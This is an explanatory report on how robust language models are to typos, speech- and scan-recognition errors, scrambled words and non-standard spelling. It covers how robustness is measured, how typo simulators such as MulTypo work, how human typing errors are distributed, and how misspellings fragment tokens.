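# Robustness of language models to typos, noisy input and non-standard writing

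## What counts as noisy input and how robustness is measured

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Most tests of these models use clean, edited prose, but the text people send is messier because they mistype, dictate, scan printed pages, leave out accents and write informally. Noise is any departure from standard written form that leaves the intended meaning recoverable. Robustness to noise is the degree to which a model still answers correctly when its input is noisy. This definition of noise excludes rewording a question or rearranging its layout.

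The same question can arrive in many forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean | When should I turn the heat down under the purée? |
| Keyboard slip | When shoukd I turn the heat down under the purée? |
| Scanning error | When should I tum the heat down under the purée? |
| Mistranscribed speech | when should i turn the feet down under the purée |
| Without accents | When should I turn the heat down under the puree? |
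| Texting style | wen shud i turn the heat down under the purée |

Anyone who cooks would give all six the same answer. The scanning error comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page images into text and can confuse "rn" with "m" because they look nearly alike. The spoken version comes from automatic speech recognition (ASR), which converts speech into text and typically drops punctuation and gets some words wrong.

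### Errors and legitimate variants

"Shoukd" and "expkains" are non-words, meaning that no dictionary lists them, so a program can spot them by looking them up. "Expkains" comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Dictionary lookup will not catch an error like "feet", which is a real word, so only the neighbouring words can reveal it. French produces such errors easily. For example, "d'eux" (of them) without its apostrophe is "deux" (two), and "sûr" (sure) without its accent is "sur" (on). Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, built a French test around missing apostrophes, missing accents and key slips. They excluded these collisions but allowed milder ones, such as "d'une" becoming "dune", where the context settled the meaning. They also discarded any simulated key slip that spelled another common French word.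 This last rule is sensible, but it means that their keyboard results concern almost only non-words, while people's actual key slips produce both non-words and real words.

English accepts "puree" with or without the accent, so neither spelling is an error. "Shud" is nonstandard, but the writer probably knows the standard spelling and chose not to use it. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of five languages write altered versions of simple questions. Many of these versions use similar variants, such as traditional instead of simplified Chinese characters, Farsi with or without its optional vowel marks, and regional dialects, so there is no mistake to correct even if a model does worse on them.

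Noise also differs by origin. It is natural when people or recognition systems produced it, and synthetic when a program inserted it by rule. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, made both from one set of questions. For natural typing noise, three people retyped the questions without seeing their own output, so they could not correct themselves. For synthetic noise, a program replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours or inserted misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Although people originally made these misspellings, they count as synthetic because they come from other sentences.

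### How text becomes tokens

Before any of these strings reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on that list. The model therefore receives numbers instead of letters. It uses each number to look up a vector, a row of values learned in training, and computes with vectors from then on. As Altıntaş and colleagues explain, one tokenizer may keep "dogs" as a single token, while another may split it into "dog" and "s". The split lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog".

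A vocabulary of whole words has no number for a new word. Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and used a dictionary for the rest. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) solved this problem by adapting byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994. The adapted algorithm splits every word in a body of text into characters. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these two steps until it has made a chosen number of merges.

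A toy corpus in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The most frequent pair is u‑g, which occurs 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so the first merge creates "ug". After a recount, the most frequent pair is u‑n, with 16 occurrences, and the second merge creates "un". The third merge joins "h" and "ug", which occur together 15 times, into "hug". The vocabulary then consists of the seven single letters plus "ug", "un" and "hug".

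The word "bug" is correctly spelled but absent from the corpus. The tokenizer splits it into b, u and g, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The first merge joins u and g, and the other two don't apply, so "bug" becomes two tokens, "b" and "ug", whereas "hug" becomes one. Sennrich and colleagues give a similar case in which "lower", unseen in training, becomes "low" and "er".

Real vocabularies range from tens of thousands of entries to more than 250,000, but they too depend on how frequent a string is, not on whether it is spelled correctly. A tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" may well have a single token for that typo. Most misspellings are rare, though, so they split into more tokens, or less common ones, than the correct word would. This fragmentation disrupts both the content the model receives and how it distributes attention over the sentence. A wrong but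 real word, such as "feet" in place of "heat", usually avoids fragmentation because it is about as common a string as the intended word.

### Drops and flips

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions, first clean and then with noise.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean input | 90 | 40 |
| Right, then wrong under noise | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong, then right under noise | 1 | 4 |
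| Right on noisy input | 82 | 36 |
| Absolute drop | 8 points | 4 points |
| Relative drop | 8.9% | 10% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | 10% | 20% |

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by clean accuracy. The flip rate in the last row is the share of answers that are right on clean input but wrong on noisy input. The strong model is twice as fragile as the weak one by absolute drop, but slightly more robust by relative drop and clearly more robust by flip rate.

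Published results show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues altered one character in 10% of the words of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Qwen lost more points (13.9 against 12.1) but a much smaller share of its original accuracy (16% against 30%).

Altıntaş and colleagues prefer the relative drop because it accounts for different starting scores, which is reasonable. But it also makes strong models look more robust, because the same loss is divided by a larger number. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the relative drop shrinks from 9.9% for the smallest of Google's Gemma models to 3.7% for the largest, and conclude that larger size makes models more robust. Calculating from their scores,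 however, we find that the smallest model lost about 2.4 points and the largest about 2.3, so the relative drop shrank mainly because the largest model started with a higher score.

Very weak models raise the opposite problem, because they answer so few clean questions correctly that noise can barely lower their scores. Altıntaş and colleagues guard against this by choosing easy questions, each of which more than 70% of their models answered correctly in its clean form.

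Both kinds of drop are net figures, so answers that change from wrong to right can offset many that change from right to wrong. In the French test, at the higher of two noise settings, Qwen3-8B lost 1.79 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 1.34, relative drops of 2.4% and 2.1%. Yet 5.3% of all Gemma's answers went from right to wrong, compared with 3.4% of Qwen's. Gemma had the smaller drop only because 4.0% of its answers went from wrong to right, compared with 1.6% of Qwen's.

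Typos sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, probably partly because of near-ties. When a model's first and second choices are almost equally probable, a small change in the input can switch the answer in either direction. Yu and colleagues sorted the originally correct answers by the gap in probability between these two choices. At the higher setting, the quarter with the narrowest gaps accounted for between 63% and 94% of the right-to-wrong flips, depending on the model.

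Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found much larger cancellations, although they put strings of pseudo-words before each question rather than changing its spelling. On a set of short factual questions, Mistral-Large-3 lost 1.8 points on average but about 52 points on the worst-affected tenth.

Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same clean question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A study that uses random sampling and asks each version of a question only once therefore counts some of these chance flips as damage from noise. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to every clean question, drew mock "before" and "after" groups from those answers, and subtracted the instability that appeared without any change of input. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by always taking the most probable next token,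 and Yu and colleagues by comparing the probabilities of the answer options directly.

Studies also calculate flip rates differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of paraphrasing, divides by the number of originally correct answers, as in the table above. Yu and colleagues divide by the number of all questions. Divided by originally correct answers instead, their rates of 3.4% and 5.3% become about 4.6% and 8.5%. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts any change of label, including a change from one wrong answer to another. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their labels under the same kind of alteration, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

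Noise can lower the probability a model gives to the correct answer without changing which answer it picks. In the French test, Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B (0.7 points against 1.3), but the average probability it gave to the correct answer fell slightly more (1.5 points against 1.4).

### Why noise rates do not compare

The noise rate is the share of either words or characters that the noise alters, and the same percentage means much more noise when it refers to characters. In a text of 100 five-letter words, changing one letter in 10% of the words produces 10 wrong letters out of 500, or 2%. Changing 10% of the letters produces 50 wrong letters. If these fall at random, about 41 words contain at least one, and about 8 of those contain two or more.

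Ravichander and colleagues measured both character and word error rates on the same texts. Their synthetic typing errors affected 4.1% of characters and 23.9% of words, so either figure would accurately describe the same test. Their synthetic speech errors affected a similar share of characters, 4.0%, but only 16.6% of words, presumably because a speech recogniser tends to replace a whole word, whereas a typing slip changes one letter. The people who retyped the questions got 7.4% of words wrong.

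Results can be hard to compare even when studies use the same error rate. Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered the scores of the six models in the French test by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. In the English tests of Zhu and colleagues, the same rate of these errors lowered the scores of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by between 11 and 15 points on average. The two studies used different languages, models, tasks and rules for placing errors. The French program, for example, did not alter numbers, first letters or words of under four letters. Neither study separates the effects of these differences. Studies also differ in which part of the input they alter. Zhao and colleagues kept the task instructions clean, and Ravichander and colleagues altered the question but never the passage that contained the answer.

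### Changes that alter the answer

A typo in a number can change the correct answer to a problem. If a swap turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", a model that calculates correctly from 84 is marked wrong, as a careful person would be. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave numbers unchanged, whether in digits or in words such as "three", and accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic.

Zhu and colleagues make no such exemption. They swapped adjacent characters in 10% of the words of GSM8K. Of the answers that were originally right, 77% became wrong when a swap affected a numeral, and 33% when none did. They attribute the difference to evidence that appears only once in the problem and cannot be inferred from the rest. They also point out that a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral, so no corrector could restore the original. Such cases are not noise if noise means a recoverable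 change. Part of the GSM8K loss therefore comes from changed questions, but the 33% loss without numeral swaps is large enough to support their finding of fragility, though the effect is smaller.

Digits are the clearest case, but reviewers of the French test also rejected any variant that had lost letters expressing negation. Three of them checked a random 210 of its 4,200 question sets, plus a few that an automatic screen had flagged, and the team replaced four.

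Natural noise can make a question impossible to understand. The speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" as "how many friends tons of defence UNK for the UNK", where UNK marks a word outside its vocabulary. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT, an early language model from Google, had answered correctly from clean text but missed after Google's own speech recognition system transcribed them. The transcript was meaningless for 28% of these questions. The user still gets a wrong answer in such cases, but the problem should be fixed in the recogniser rather than the language model.

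## Human typing errors, simulated errors and human readers

Most typing errors are one of four types. A substitution replaces one character with another ("typust" for "typist"), an insertion adds a character ("typoist"), an omission drops one ("tpist"), and a transposition swaps two neighbours ("shoudl" for "should"). These examples come from *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *Spelling Error Trends and Patterns in Sindhi* (2014) repeats Damerau's early estimate that about 80% of typing errors fall into these four categories, and Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021) cite a range of 80% to 95% in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*.

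The same change to a word can have different causes. In describing how its search engine handles spelling, Google distinguishes slips of the finger from guesses by people who don't know the spelling. Slips alone produce more than 10,000 variants of queries like "YouTube", including "ytoube" and "7outub". People looking for "gobbledygook" type guesses like "garbledygook", where two letters are wrong for reasons unrelated to the position of the keys. Programs that insert typos into test questions mostly imitate slips.

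### Which errors are common

Kuznetsov and Urdiales, who build search for the software company HubSpot, collected human typos from its logs. They looked for pairs of queries that one user had typed close together and that differed by a single edit, and treated one query as correct if it was at least 15 times as popular as the other. They found about 196,000 pairs in 94 million queries. Shi and colleagues report error rates for 5,140 samples of phone typing from a large online test in which people could use backspace but had no autocorrect. The table compares both with MulTypo, the program Zhao and colleagues used to generate typos for their multilingual tests.

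| Share of all errors | Search queries (Kuznetsov and Urdiales) | Phone typing (Shi and colleagues) | MulTypo's settings (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 39% | 47% | 28% |
| Insertion | 33% | 26% | 15% |
| Omission | 18% | 25% | 28% |
| Transposition | 11% | 2% | 28% |

MulTypo makes far too many swaps by either human standard. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) also found that swaps were rare. Zhao and colleagues took their proportions from an older study of keystroke logs, which include errors that typists later erased as well as those they left. Swaps may also be more common on a full keyboard than on a phone, since they often happen when two hands get out of step. Still, anyone simulating the messages people type to chatbots should probably use fewer swaps.

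Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that errors in their search queries, which average about one and a half words, tend to fall late in a word. The real tendency is probably stronger than their data show, because they removed every pair in which the supposed typo was just the beginning of the correct query. They did this to avoid mistaking half-typed queries for typos, but it also removed every word that lost its last letter. Longer words also contain more errors, as expected if each keystroke carries some risk.

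The rate and type of typing errors vary greatly with who is typing. Shi and colleagues compiled results from earlier experiments in which people typed on touchscreens and could not correct their errors. Eight young adults made substitutions at a rate of 3.5% and all other errors at a combined rate of about 0.5%. Eight people with Parkinson's disease made substitutions at 12.4% and insertions at 6.6%, which the original researchers attributed to hand tremor. Among fifteen people aged 67 to 89, omissions were the most common error, at 10.8%. The groups are tiny, but they differ so much that a simulator with one fixed mix of errors can match at most one of them.

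### How many errors reach a model

A language model receives only the errors that the writer did not fix. Thirty Finnish typists told to leave no mistakes corrected errors amounting to 9.4% of their keystrokes and left 0.6%. The people in the online test were faster and less careful, correcting 5.0% and leaving 3.4%. Errors go uncorrected partly because phone typists, according to eye tracking, look at the keys 60% to 70% of the time and glance at their text only about four times per sentence.

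In 148 samples typed with autocorrect on, people left 3.4% of keystrokes wrong, the same rate as people typing without it, though they made fewer corrections by hand. When autocorrect guesses wrong, it also introduces a different kind of error, a correctly spelled word that the writer didn't intend. Keyboard simulators aren't designed to produce these errors.

The best-known counts of misspelled input come from search engines. Google says one query in ten is misspelled. Kuznetsov and Urdiales cite earlier studies that found misspellings in 10% to 15% of web search queries, up to 20% of rare queries and 26% of queries to academic search engines. There seems to be no comparable public count for chatbot prompts, and the search figures don't apply to them directly because prompts are usually longer. If a query has three words on average and errors are independent, one misspelled query in ten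 means about 3.5% of words are misspelled. At that rate, 83% of 50-word prompts would contain at least one misspelling.

The keystroke figures give a rough check on the noise rates that researchers choose. If errors were spread evenly over five-letter words, those that the Finnish typists left in their text would put typos in about 3% of words, and those of the online typists in about 16%. The people who retyped questions for NoiseQA fell between the two. A test with typos in 10% of words is therefore realistic for a hasty writer. Rates of 40% and 70%, which Zhao and colleagues also use, are stress tests for most people, but not for everyone. The typists with Parkinson's and the oldest typists each got about 21% of characters wrong, which by the same calculation puts typos in around 70% of words. But they had no way to correct their text, and few people would send a message with that many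 typos if they could correct it first.

### How MulTypo works

MulTypo takes a clean text and a noise rate and inserts typos one at a time. For each typo it does the following:

1. It picks a word, with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. One-letter words and words containing a number are off limits.
2. It picks an operation: substitution, omission or transposition with a probability of 28.25% each, or insertion with 15.25%.
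3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the letters between rising in equal steps.
4. It applies the operation. New letters come from the keys immediately left and right on the language's own keyboard, and swaps may only involve letters that belong to different hands in ten-finger typing.
5. If the result is invalid or leaves the word unchanged, it tries another operation on the same word. If the typo succeeds, it halves the word's weight, so that the errors spread out.

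At a noise rate of 25%, MulTypo adds two typos to the eight-word sentence "Anna packs three boxes of tomatoes every morning". It skips "three" because it is a number word, and chooses among the other seven words with probability proportional to the square root of their length. These square roots add up to 15.6, so "tomatoes", with eight letters and a root of 2.83, has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 9% for "of".

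Suppose the program draws the word "tomatoes" and a substitution error. The word's seven available positions have weights from 0.1 to 0.2 that sum to 1.05, so the final "s" has a 19% chance of being chosen and the first "o" about 10%. Suppose the program picks the second "o", which has a 16% chance. Its neighbours on an English keyboard are "i" and "p", and the program picks "p", which gives "tomatpes". The weight of "tomatoes" then drops to 1.41, and its chance of being drawn in the next round to 10%.

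The second draw selects "morning" and a transposition. The swapped letters must be typed by different hands, which rules out the first "n" and the "i" because the right hand types both. The last two letters can be swapped because the right hand types "n" and the left types "g". The resulting sentence, "Anna packs three boxes of tomatpes every mornign", looks like something a person might send.

Some design choices make the simulated typos milder than real ones. A 16-letter word is only twice as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word, whereas an equal risk per keystroke would make it four times as likely. The program never changes the first letter of a word, although Google's own examples include "7outub". The rule that protects numbers covers any word containing a listed string, so if "one" is on the list, "money" and "phone" are protected too. Because the program is based only on keys,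 it can't produce "garbledygook".

The team's released software, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, differs from the algorithm in the paper. It also counts the keys above and below as neighbours, and users can change the mix of errors or turn off the protection of numbers. Two studies that both report MulTypo typos at 10% may therefore have used quite different tests.

### Whether people find the typos natural

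To check how realistic their program's typos were, Zhao and colleagues compared them with those of a naive program, which applies the same four operations without regard to the keyboard. At least 15 people per language judged 30 sentences each, 15 from each program, and marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural.

| Language | MulTypo sentences judged natural, of 15 | Naive sentences judged natural, of 15 |
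|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| French | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Greek | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 6.6 |

MulTypo clearly beat the naive program in six languages. In Arabic the naive program did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The raters' command of the language doesn't explain this, because the Arabic and Russian groups had exactly the same mix of native, near-native and non-native speakers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may miss something specific to Arabic. When they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the sentences instead, Arabic was again the only language, out of twelve, without a significant difference.

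The test is less convincing than its statistical significance suggests. The instructions told raters that natural typos resemble mistakes people make on a physical keyboard, and gave the influence of layout and adjacent keys as the example. The two programs differ in exactly this respect, so the definition favoured MulTypo. Even in English, the raters rejected a third of MulTypo's sentences, but they never saw real human typos, so it's impossible to say whether this is a poor result. Some of the rejections must come from the noise rates, since two thirds of the sentences had typos in 40% or 70% of their words, and the raters found dense typos less natural whichever program had made them.

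### How the simulator changes the result

Zhao and colleagues then tested one small model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on the same tasks with noise from MulTypo, the naive program and WikiTypo. WikiTypo is a dictionary of misspellings that Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected from Wikipedia's edit history for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. The scores below are averages over English, German, French and Hindi.

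| Noise | Maths, 10% of words | Maths, 40% | Maths, 70% | Reading, 10% of words | Reading, 40% | Reading, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| WikiTypo | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

On grade-school maths with typos in 40% of words, the model scores 26.0, 36.2 or 42.7 depending on which program generated the typos. The spread is wider at 70%. As the share of words with typos rises from 10% to 70%, the model loses about three quarters of its maths score under naive noise and a little over a quarter under MulTypo. A researcher would therefore judge the model very fragile using naive noise but fairly robust using MulTypo. The choice of program matters much less for multiple-choice reading questions, and hardly at all for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where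 the three scores at 40% lie within 1.4 points of each other.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They argue that realistic typos occur on the web, so the model has seen similar ones before. But at least part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and the naive program may not. The paper says only that the naive program ignores the constraints of the keyboard layout, which doesn't settle whether it altered numbers. If it did, it changed some of the questions themselves, and the GSM8K test by Zhu and colleagues showed how much that hurts performance.

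MulTypo's protection of numbers can't explain the whole gap between its scores and those under naive noise. At a 10% typo rate, the model scored 43.4 under MulTypo and 35.7 under naive noise on a broad multiple-choice exam, where most questions need no arithmetic. MulTypo leaves first letters unchanged, which may have helped there. In a second comparison, with Qwen3-4B, naive noise did significantly more damage on maths and reading at every rate, but not on that exam. The released package lets users switch off the protection of numbers, so it would be easy to test how far the maths score falls without it.

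Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with naive edits and WikiTypo's harvested misspellings across five tasks and three noise rates. Models scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 cases, and they scored lower with the harvested misspellings than with MulTypo in 13. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that MulTypo generally does more damage than the naive edits and less than the harvested errors. If the harvested errors are more realistic, MulTypo understates how much typos hurt.

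### What each kind of noise can show

Harvested errors also have problems. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected word pairs from 320,000 pages, each made up of a word removed in an edit and the word added, that differed by exactly one inserted, deleted or substituted character (a Levenshtein distance of one). The dictionary has 9,370 entries for English, 15,000 for German and 3,300 for Hindi. Swapping two letters counts as two edits, so the collection should contain no transpositions. It also includes pairs that aren't typos. An editor who changes "cat" to "cats" may be correcting a fact, and Zhao and colleagues note that some entries replace a word with one of a different meaning. Such changes alter the question, which may explain some of WikiTypo's extra damage.

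Inserting a real misspelling into a new sentence produces synthetic noise and loses the circumstances in which someone made the error. A program chooses which word to misspell, and it can only choose words that are in its dictionary of misspellings. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had to use a keyboard simulator for a test about names of people and places, because misspelled names are rare in their collection. Belinkov and Bisk had earlier inserted collected errors into text for machine translation.

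The best argument for using realistic noise comes from spelling correction. Kuznetsov and Urdiales trained two identical correctors, one on typos that followed the patterns in their search logs and one on uniformly random typos. The corrector trained on realistic typos fixed 56.8% of real search typos, and the other fixed 43.7%. On three public lists of misspellings, the advantage was only 2 to 4 points. So human errors have a common pattern that random edits lack, but most of the gain on search typos came from matching one group of users.

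Simulating the causes of typing errors, and not just their results, is difficult. Shi and colleagues built a simulated typist with eyes, a finger and a fallible memory, which can hit a neighbouring key, forget a letter or overlook a typo while proofreading. For young adults who can't correct their text, it produces 2.5% substitutions, close to the measured 3.5%. For the much larger group of phone typists with a backspace key, it produces 6.4% substitutions, while people left only 1.8%, and it reproduces almost none of their insertions and omissions.

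Which noise to use depends on the question. The best data for predicting how a product will perform with its users is text that those users typed. Of the evidence covered so far in this report, NoiseQA's retyped questions come closest, though retyping a sentence is not the same as composing one. Simulators are useful when a researcher needs to vary the noise rate or cover a dozen languages, as long as the results aren't treated as a forecast of performance with users. Naive edits are useful for finding a model's breaking point but are a poor basis for claims about typos.

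### How people read scrambled words

Comparisons between models and human readers usually start from a message that has circulated online for years. Written in scrambled spelling, it credits Cambridge University with discovering that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, reproduce the message and call the attribution false. Graham Rawlinson had studied the effect, jokingly called "typoglycemia", in a 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham.

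Keith Rayner and colleagues measured reading speed in 2006 and found that jumbled letters slow people down, more so when the jumbling reaches the beginning of a word. This contradicts the claim in the message that people can read such text without any problem. Sperduti and Moreo likewise conclude from the psychological research that readers tolerate rearranged letters, but with some difficulty.

The message is also much easier to read than other text scrambled by the same rule could be. Of its 69 words, 33 have their normal spelling, mostly because words of up to three letters have nothing to rearrange. Another 12 have four letters, so only the middle two can be swapped, as in "wrod" and "taht". Most of the longer words keep their letters near their proper places. Two words break the rule: "iprmoetnt" has an "e" where "important" has an "a", and "rscheearch" has two letters too many. Readers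 can still read these, which suggests that they rely on the sentence as much as on the letters.

Scrambling could in principle make some words impossible to tell apart. For example, "form" and "from" have the same first and last letters, and the same inner letters in a different order. Sperduti and Moreo counted such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Scrambling only the inner letters makes 1,372 words ambiguous, or 0.12% of the vocabulary. Scrambling all the letters, which also makes "who" and "how" ambiguous, raises the count to 13,904, or 1.27%.

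These percentages understate the problem because some of the ambiguous words are very common. In a corpus of roughly 100 million words, multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences in the first case and 36 million in the second. About a third of running text is therefore ambiguous without context when every letter is out of order.

When a scrambled word could be any of several words, clean surrounding text is nearly always enough to identify the right one. Sperduti and Moreo masked each ambiguous word and had BERT choose between the candidates. BERT preferred the right one in 97% of cases under either kind of scrambling. Because the rest of the sentence was clean, the experiment doesn't show that a model can use context when the neighbouring words are scrambled too.

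### How models read scrambled words

Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, asked models to restore scrambled sentences and measured how much of the edit distance to the original they removed. When every word kept its first and last letters, GPT-4 removed 97% of that distance, GPT-3.5 90% and the open model Falcon-180B 88%. People can read such text too. When all the letters of every word were in random order, a human reader would have had to solve each word as an anagram. Falcon-180B then removed only 13% of the distance and GPT-3.5 73%, but GPT-4 still removed 96%. The models date from 2023, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed early on that a strong model can cope with text that people find close to unreadable, even though scrambling breaks up the model's familiar tokens.

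In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that models, unlike people, don't rely on context to make sense of scrambled words. They scrambled the inside of long words in sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave the sentences to three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured the similarity between the vector for the intact word and the vector for the last token of the scrambled one. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

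At the first layer, the model's representation of the scrambled word was unrelated to that of the original. By the last layer, the similarity rose to nearly 1 when a quarter of the word's inner letters were out of order, but only to about 0.5 when all of them were. These results hardly changed when Wei and colleagues replaced the surrounding words with underscores, even when no context remained, so the models were apparently reconstructing the word from its letters alone. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, as if the model had interpreted them as different words.

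Wei and colleagues contrast this with human readers, who turn to context when the form of a word is not enough. The contrast is stronger than their evidence supports. They tested no people and relied on earlier literature for how humans read. All their words had at least ten letters, and a scrambled word that long seldom has more than one solution, so context had little to add. Words such as "form" and "from", which share the same letters, would be a fairer test. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector at the end of a word can't reflect anything that follows it, whereas a person can read on and come back.

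### Restoring a sentence and using it

Restoring a scrambled sentence differs from answering a question about it, and Cao and colleagues tested the two separately. In the restoration test, the model only has to rewrite the sentence, so it can work on one word at a time and use its own clean output as context for the next. A user who sends a question with typos wants the answer straight away, so the model has to work out the words and solve the problem together, unless it restates the question first.

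A high recovery rate can also mask important errors. GPT-4's restorations of fully scrambled sentences still differed from the originals by about five character edits on average. A difference that small might be harmless in most sentences, but it is enough to get a name or number wrong.

A model can often do a task without recovering every word. With MulTypo typos in 70% of words, the small Gemma model still answered 62% of four-option reading questions correctly, presumably because enough of the passage and the options was still readable for the model to match them. In a maths problem, however, a model can get the answer wrong because it fails to recover one word, if that word indicates what to do with a quantity.

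## What a misspelling does to tokens and inside the model

A reader recognises "asssembly" as "assembly" with an extra "s", but a language model may not receive the token for "assembly" at all. In an example from *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer has a single token for "assembly" but splits "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly", neither of which means anything like the original word.

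Suppose "assembly" was one of ten tokens in a sentence. After the typo, the sentence has eleven tokens, nine of them original and two new. Token survival, the share of original tokens still present, is 90%. Token-edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it is two, because "ass" replaces "assembly" and "sembly" is inserted. Deleting the word would give a distance of one, so by this measure the typo changes the input more than leaving the word out does.

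The odd token "sembly" exists because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. Once "assembly" has its own token, "sembly" hardly ever appears alone, so the model is seldom trained on it. Sun and colleagues estimate that such leftover tokens make up 4% to 10% of the English tokens in six widely used tokenizers. To measure their effect, the researchers altered 10,000 questions so that each contained one. Scores fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for Qwen3-32B. When they changed the tokenizer to use more common tokens instead, scores on the altered questions rose by just 0.5 and 0.2 points. Unfamiliar tokens evidently do some harm, but a single one seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one.

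### A typo compared with a missing word

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character replacements with the random removal of whole words. At the same noise rate, character replacements produced 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance that word removals did. The ratio held for five types of tokenizer and was highest at low noise rates.

Much of that ratio arises because errors in 10% of characters damage far more than 10% of words. Tao and colleagues also report that changing one character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word alters 1.0 to 1.7. A single typo therefore alters perhaps two or three times as many tokens as a single missing word.

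They then asked how quickly performance falls as noise increases, and fitted this formula to each model:

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here ε is the noise rate, ρ(ε) is the model's score at that rate and ρ(0) is its clean score, so the left side is the share of the clean score that remains. The decay rate k sets how steeply the curve falls, and 1 − A is the share that remains however high the noise gets. When A is 1, the score falls toward zero, and each equal increase in noise removes the same fraction of what is left. With k = 1.5, for example, 86% of the score remains at a noise rate of 10%, and 86% of that, or 74%, remains at 20%.

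Tao and colleagues first applied the formula to nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that similar sentences get similar vectors. A was about 1 for all nine. Their decay rates were nearly identical when words were missing (1.41 to 1.57), but ranged from 5.68 to 8.70 under character noise. The formula describes the effect of character noise only roughly. At 10% character noise, it predicts that the models keep 42% to 57% of their score, but they kept 51% to 63%.

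With 30% of words missing, the nine models kept between 63% and 65% of their scores, a spread of two points. With 10% of characters wrong, they lost a similar amount, but the spread was twelve points, so the divergence isn't just a result of character noise being harsher.

Tao and colleagues attribute this to differences in how tokenizers split a damaged word. Across all nine embedding models, the standard deviation of the scores under character noise was 14.2% of their mean. It was 5.6% in one group of models that shared a tokenizer and 8.6% in another. But models that share a tokenizer are often similar in other ways, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole difference.

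The evidence is weaker for the kind of model that answers questions. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted the next-token probabilities of 18 such models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The spread between models was 2.0% with missing words and 4.8% with character noise, so the models did diverge, but much less. The detailed results also contain a counterexample, since most of the variation appears even among models that share a tokenizer. On a scale where 0 means no change, 10% character noise produced shifts of 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models, and of 0.266 to 0.363 across the seven Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer.

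Tao and colleagues ran a more direct test with CANINE, a model that reads one character at a time, so a typo can't fragment anything. They gave it the same training as three models with subword tokenizers. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the other three kept 53% on average. Fragmentation probably explains the 17-point gap, but CANINE lost 30% of its score without any fragmentation, which suggests that the wrong letters themselves do more damage than the way the tokenizer splits them.

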